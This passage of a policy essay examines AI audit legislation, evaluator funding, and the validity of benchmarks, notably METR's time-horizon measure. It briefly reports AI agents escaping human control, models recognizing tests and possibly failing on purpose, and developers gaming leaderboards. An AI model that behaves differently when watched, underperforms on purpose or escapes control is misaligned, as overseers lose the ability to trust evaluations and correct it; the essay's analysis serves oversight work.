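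The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies as a neutral intermediary, and help new auditors enter the market. Fees from companies that opt in would support it. Voluntary participation makes the plan easier to pass, but it also lets companies avoid the clearinghouse, and the developers most in need of a strict auditor have the least reason to join. They would have more reason if buyers, insurers or regulators gave more weight to clearinghouse audits.

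The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it proposes that accredited private auditors do the testing under government oversight.

Either plan would create a new position that could become entrenched. A single fund that buys nearly all AI evaluations would have more influence over what counts as a good evaluation than any evaluator has now. If its committee preferred one kind of test, evaluators with other ideas would have few other buyers. Kalkar and colleagues include published selection rules, fixed terms for committee members and grants outside the main contracts, which would reduce this danger. Despite the remaining risk, a fund seems better than issuer-pays for a market with so few clients.

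### Which dangers the laws cover

The laws also determine which risks evaluators will learn to measure, because evaluators build expertise in the evaluations that companies must buy. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks from the largest developers. The July FRONTIER text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon, certain serious acts by a model without human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

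That definition would exclude a chatbot that contributed to sixty deaths in sixty separate homes, or a hiring system that unfairly rejected 100,000 applicants. Kalkar and colleagues object to this neglect of ordinary harms. They think it reflects the developers' own agenda and point out that a draft bill from Anthropic used a similar threshold for government action, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They fear that money and training will produce evaluators who are skilled at answering the developers' questions but of little help to a hospital or school that wants to know whether a product works there.

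The criticism fits Illinois and the FRONTIER Act better than it fits California or Connecticut. California's SB 813 refers to the risks of AI systems in general, and Connecticut will assess systems against standards that cover harms the state selects. What California's IVOs examine will depend on the criteria the agency writes and on who pays for evaluations. If frontier developers are the main customers, IVOs could examine a narrower set of risks than the law covers.

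Supporters of the narrower focus have good reasons too. A court can order an employer to compensate rejected applicants, but no developer could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, so lawsuits alone give developers too little reason to prevent one. Employment, consumer and medical regulators already have some authority over ordinary harms. A small profession could also evaluate all of the few frontier developers, but not the millions of companies that use AI.

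In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a letter with other organizations asking Senate leaders to require independent audits of advanced models (ARI, 2026). The signatories cited incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human control. They included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which usually work on everyday harms to consumers and children. The signatories called the safeguards they requested a minimum and said that other measures, such as rules to protect children from chatbots, also deserved attention.

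A law that covers ordinary harms may still not be useful. In 2021 New York City required audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A broad law could also fail if thousands of companies had to buy audits from a profession that barely exists and received only superficial checklists.

Kalkar and colleagues would require independent evaluation only for uses of AI where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight is weak. Their reasoning is close to that behind the catastrophic-risk laws. They differ mainly in seeing the danger in how people use a model rather than in the model itself. If the same model drafts emails and screens job applicants, they would require an evaluation only for the screening.

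A legislature could begin with catastrophic risks and add other duties later if it designated evaluators separately for each area. METR could hold a designation for loss of control, and a group of employment specialists could apply for one on hiring tools without first proving that it can test a model for biological weapons. If a state instead created one general license with criteria written for frontier models, the employment specialists would probably fail to qualify, and employers would find only approved auditors that had never examined a hiring decision.

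## How good are the AI tests that may become fixed?

A state that approves an evaluator usually accepts the evaluator's tests too. California's agency will judge the benchmarks that applicants propose, and the easiest ones to propose are those already in use. If these became official today, the law would fix in place tests that focus heavily on programming, are scored by software, and were written by a few organizations, often for weaker models than the current ones.

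### What makes a test valid

A test is valid if its results support the conclusions its users draw from them. Suppose every laboratory gets the same result when it drives a nail through a garage battery, but most fires start in the charger. Passing the nail test is then good evidence that fire won't spread from a punctured cell, but poor evidence that the battery is safe to keep in a garage. Most buyers will take a pass to mean that the battery is safe to keep there.

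Kalkar and colleagues distinguish a method's validity from an evaluator's competence, since an evaluator can run a method perfectly even if the method cannot support the conclusion. They point to forensic science, where reviewers have examined how much evidence supports particular techniques, and to the US nuclear regulator, whose guidance covers comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. They also argue that wide use and professional acceptance don't by themselves make a method credible. But wide use helps a standard win acceptance, so a test can become authoritative without becoming more valid.

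The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index may still rank models correctly, but an employer would be wrong to assume from a top score that a model can do the job.

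### A few benchmarks from a few institutions

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that machine-learning research communities were using fewer and fewer datasets. By June 2021, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the recorded uses. Researchers concentrate on the same tests because they need them to compare their results with earlier ones. The figures predate chatbots, but this reason still applies.

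Researchers have since documented other problems with popular benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data, and a 2025 study of leaderboard manipulation. A company can inflate its score by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model scores 70 on average, with random variation of about 3 points. A company that submits ten equally good versions can expect a best score of nearly 75, while an equally good rival that submits once can expect 70.

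### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon may be the AI measurement closest to becoming a standard. It rates a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time people need to do them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method METR used until November 2026, which works roughly as follows.

1. METR pays software, machine-learning and security professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete a task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.
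2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task.
3. The AI attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

In its simplest form, the curve gives the probability of success as 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *t* is the time a human takes to do the task and *h* is the horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a 60-minute task. Its chance is 1/(1 + 2), or one in three, for a 120-minute task and 80 percent for a 15-minute task, so its "80 percent horizon" is 15 minutes.

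METR also estimates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It raises *t*/*h*, the ratio of task length to the 50 percent horizon, to a power that it fits for each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes, which implies a power of about 0.6. With that power, its chance of completing a 24-hour task is about 40 percent, compared with one in three if the power were 1.

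The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. AI agents usually finish much faster. The human times are for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knows it. The 50 percent success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

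### Current values and the strongest models

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the measure in March 2025. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table gives some later values from METR's data, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50 percent horizon (95 percent interval) | 80 percent horizon |
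|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The intervals for the two strongest models are very wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Its suite had 228 tasks, and none took people more than 30 hours. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the results can't show how much more it could do. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR stressed that its staff meant it when they called the figure "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

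Progress was also faster than METR's own staff expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too conservative.

METR replaced the old chart on November 20, 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

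The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, where the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The original suite contained only tasks that software can check, and developers can train a model intensively on such tasks. A long time horizon on that suite was therefore good evidence of skill at programming, but weaker evidence of skill at choosing a research direction.

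### How much of the number to trust

In March, METR (2026) tested how much its own choices affected the results. Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had just lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. When METR instead changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved the 50 percent point to longer tasks.

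The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates instead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

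METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human completion times in several different ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend as well.

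A forecaster mostly needs the trend, but a law requiring an audit of every model with a horizon above 40 hours would depend on the less reliable number.

A success rate of 50 percent may be enough for assessing a dangerous ability, since a criminal whose hacking agent fails half the time can run it again, but a hospital would want something closer to 99 percent. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent and appear to have no 99 percent horizon.

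### From a research chart to a policy reference

*The New York Times* has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. No government or standards body adopted the measure. People used it because it reduced a complicated subject to units anyone understands.

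OpenAI and Google now publish data on the length of the tasks their models complete in the companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with estimates of the models' METR horizons. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the horizons by converting scores on Epoch's index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Work inside a company is also messier than METR's tasks. The comparison is a strong reason not to treat the horizon as the length of real projects that a company could hand over to an AI, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

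### A simulation of hidden test questions

Evaluators often keep test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. METR keeps about 85 percent of its old suite private, and the US government's newest hacking benchmark is classified. Dave and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, built a simulation to study the effects of this secrecy when developers, customers and investors react to the scores.

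The simulated market has six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media and four kinds of funder, and it runs for 40 months. Language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders, while the customers follow fixed rules. Each AI system has a level of skill in six areas, such as reasoning, coding and safety. Each of the 13 benchmarks weights these areas differently, and the developers have to guess the weights from their scores. Customers choose a system partly by its published scores, but their satisfaction depends on how skilled it is in the areas they need.

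Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matches. When they replaced public questions with hidden ones, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened in all ten runs on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gap widens because hidden questions may test a slightly different mix of skills. Suppose an AI system scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. A public medical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, so the system scores 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605. If the hidden version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.65. The system is no more useful to a doctor, but the hidden version gives more weight to reasoning, which developers had worked on harder because other benchmarks rewarded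 it. In a control condition where the hidden questions tested the same mix as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows how often real hidden tests differ from public ones in this way. Dave and colleagues set the benchmarks' weights by hand and decided what would satisfy the customers. When they judged the results only by customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. Starting with a different set of benchmarks removed the effect for clinical and legal reasoning in runs where simple rules replaced the language models. The simulation also leaves out developers' internal safety tests. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

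This suggests that secret test questions still need to be validated. When an evaluator hides its questions, outsiders cannot see that a medical test has become mostly a reasoning test, so someone trustworthy has to check them.

### Models that recognize tests

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. This is a serious problem for tests of behavior, such as those that check whether an agent obeys its instructions when nobody seems to be watching, because good conduct during an obvious test reveals little about conduct elsewhere. Tests of ability suffer less, since a model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, though a model could fail on purpose. A test that stays the same for years probably becomes easier to recognize, as descriptions and transcripts of it spread into training data.

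### Settle now or wait?

A common test lets people compare models. METR applied one method to models released over seven years, so it could put GPT-4, with a time horizon of 4 minutes, on the same chart as Claude Mythos Preview, with more than 17 hours. A common test also makes rules easier to enforce. Illinois can require an audit starting in 2028, but a court can't easily decide that an auditor tested too little unless there is an accepted method to compare against.

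The argument for waiting is that the tests become outdated quickly. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so a suite whose longest tasks are ten times the current horizon would be outdated in twelve months. Over the 18 to 36 months that an ISO standard usually takes, the horizon would grow between 32-fold and about 1,000-fold if the trend continued. In January 2026 METR released a larger version of its suite and acknowledged at once that the suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). The 16-hour warning came about three months later. A law that named that suite would now require developers to run a test that their models nearly always pass. The Orange Book became outdated in a similar way, but over a decade.

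If officials put off choosing a test, however, people will use whichever one is famous, and nobody will have checked whether it supports the conclusions they draw. The METR chart, for example, became a reference for policymakers while governments were still drafting their methods.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a sensible compromise. They would separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure from those that still lack a reliable method, and add duties as methods improve. An evaluator would have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question it is asked to answer. But a company could treat "no method exists" as permission to proceed, so a regulator should count that answer as an unresolved risk.

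By this reasoning, legislators could now write into law the requirements that change slowly, including which dangers an evaluator must address, how it reports uncertainty and what access it needs. The specific tasks and scoring formulas change quickly, so they belong in a list that an agency can revise without a new law.

### Rules for replacing a test

An expiry date would require those who want to keep an old test to justify it. A year seems a reasonable limit for tests of frontier models. But an expiry date can arrive before a replacement is ready, as happened with Europe's medical-device certificates, and the regulator must then extend the old test or go without one. It would help to let the old test continue for a limited time, but only as evidence that a model is dangerous. Passing a hard hacking test shows that a model is capable of harm, but a model that fails an easy one may still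 be capable of it.

The rule could also depend on results. An agency might retire a test once the best model solves, for example, 80 percent of its hardest tasks. METR's 16-hour warning served a similar purpose, but METR decided for itself when to issue it.

Evaluators can replace a test and keep results comparable by running the old and new versions on the same models for a while. When METR did this in January 2026, horizons since 2023 had doubled about every 165 days on the old suite and about every 131 days on the new one, so readers could see how much of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. This overlap also guards against the gradual drift that the 510(k) route allows.

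A test should be validated before it gains legal force and again whenever it is renewed. For a test of office work, an organization other than its author could compare the scores with results on real projects, as Epoch did. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to validate, because nobody can check a test of bioweapons knowledge against real attacks. Evaluators can still measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmless laboratory procedure. Their report should make only the claim this evidence supports, which is narrower than "this model is safe".

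Outsiders also need data to check a test. Nguyen and Fithian could reanalyze the time horizon because METR published its results for each task, and the LessWrong reanalysis also used METR's public data. Neither reanalysis required revealing the private questions. A regulator could list only tests whose results are published for each task.

METR revised its suite in January 2026, corrected its curve fitting in March, published a warning in May and introduced new tasks in November, without asking anyone's permission. Such changes would be harder if the suite were an official standard. A correction that lowers some time horizons by 20 percent could move a model below a legal threshold and free its developer from an audit, so companies and their critics would both have reason to dispute the statistics. Legislators could reduce these disputes by letting an evaluator correct errors immediately,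 with a public explanation, and by requiring an audit when any of several measures crosses its threshold.
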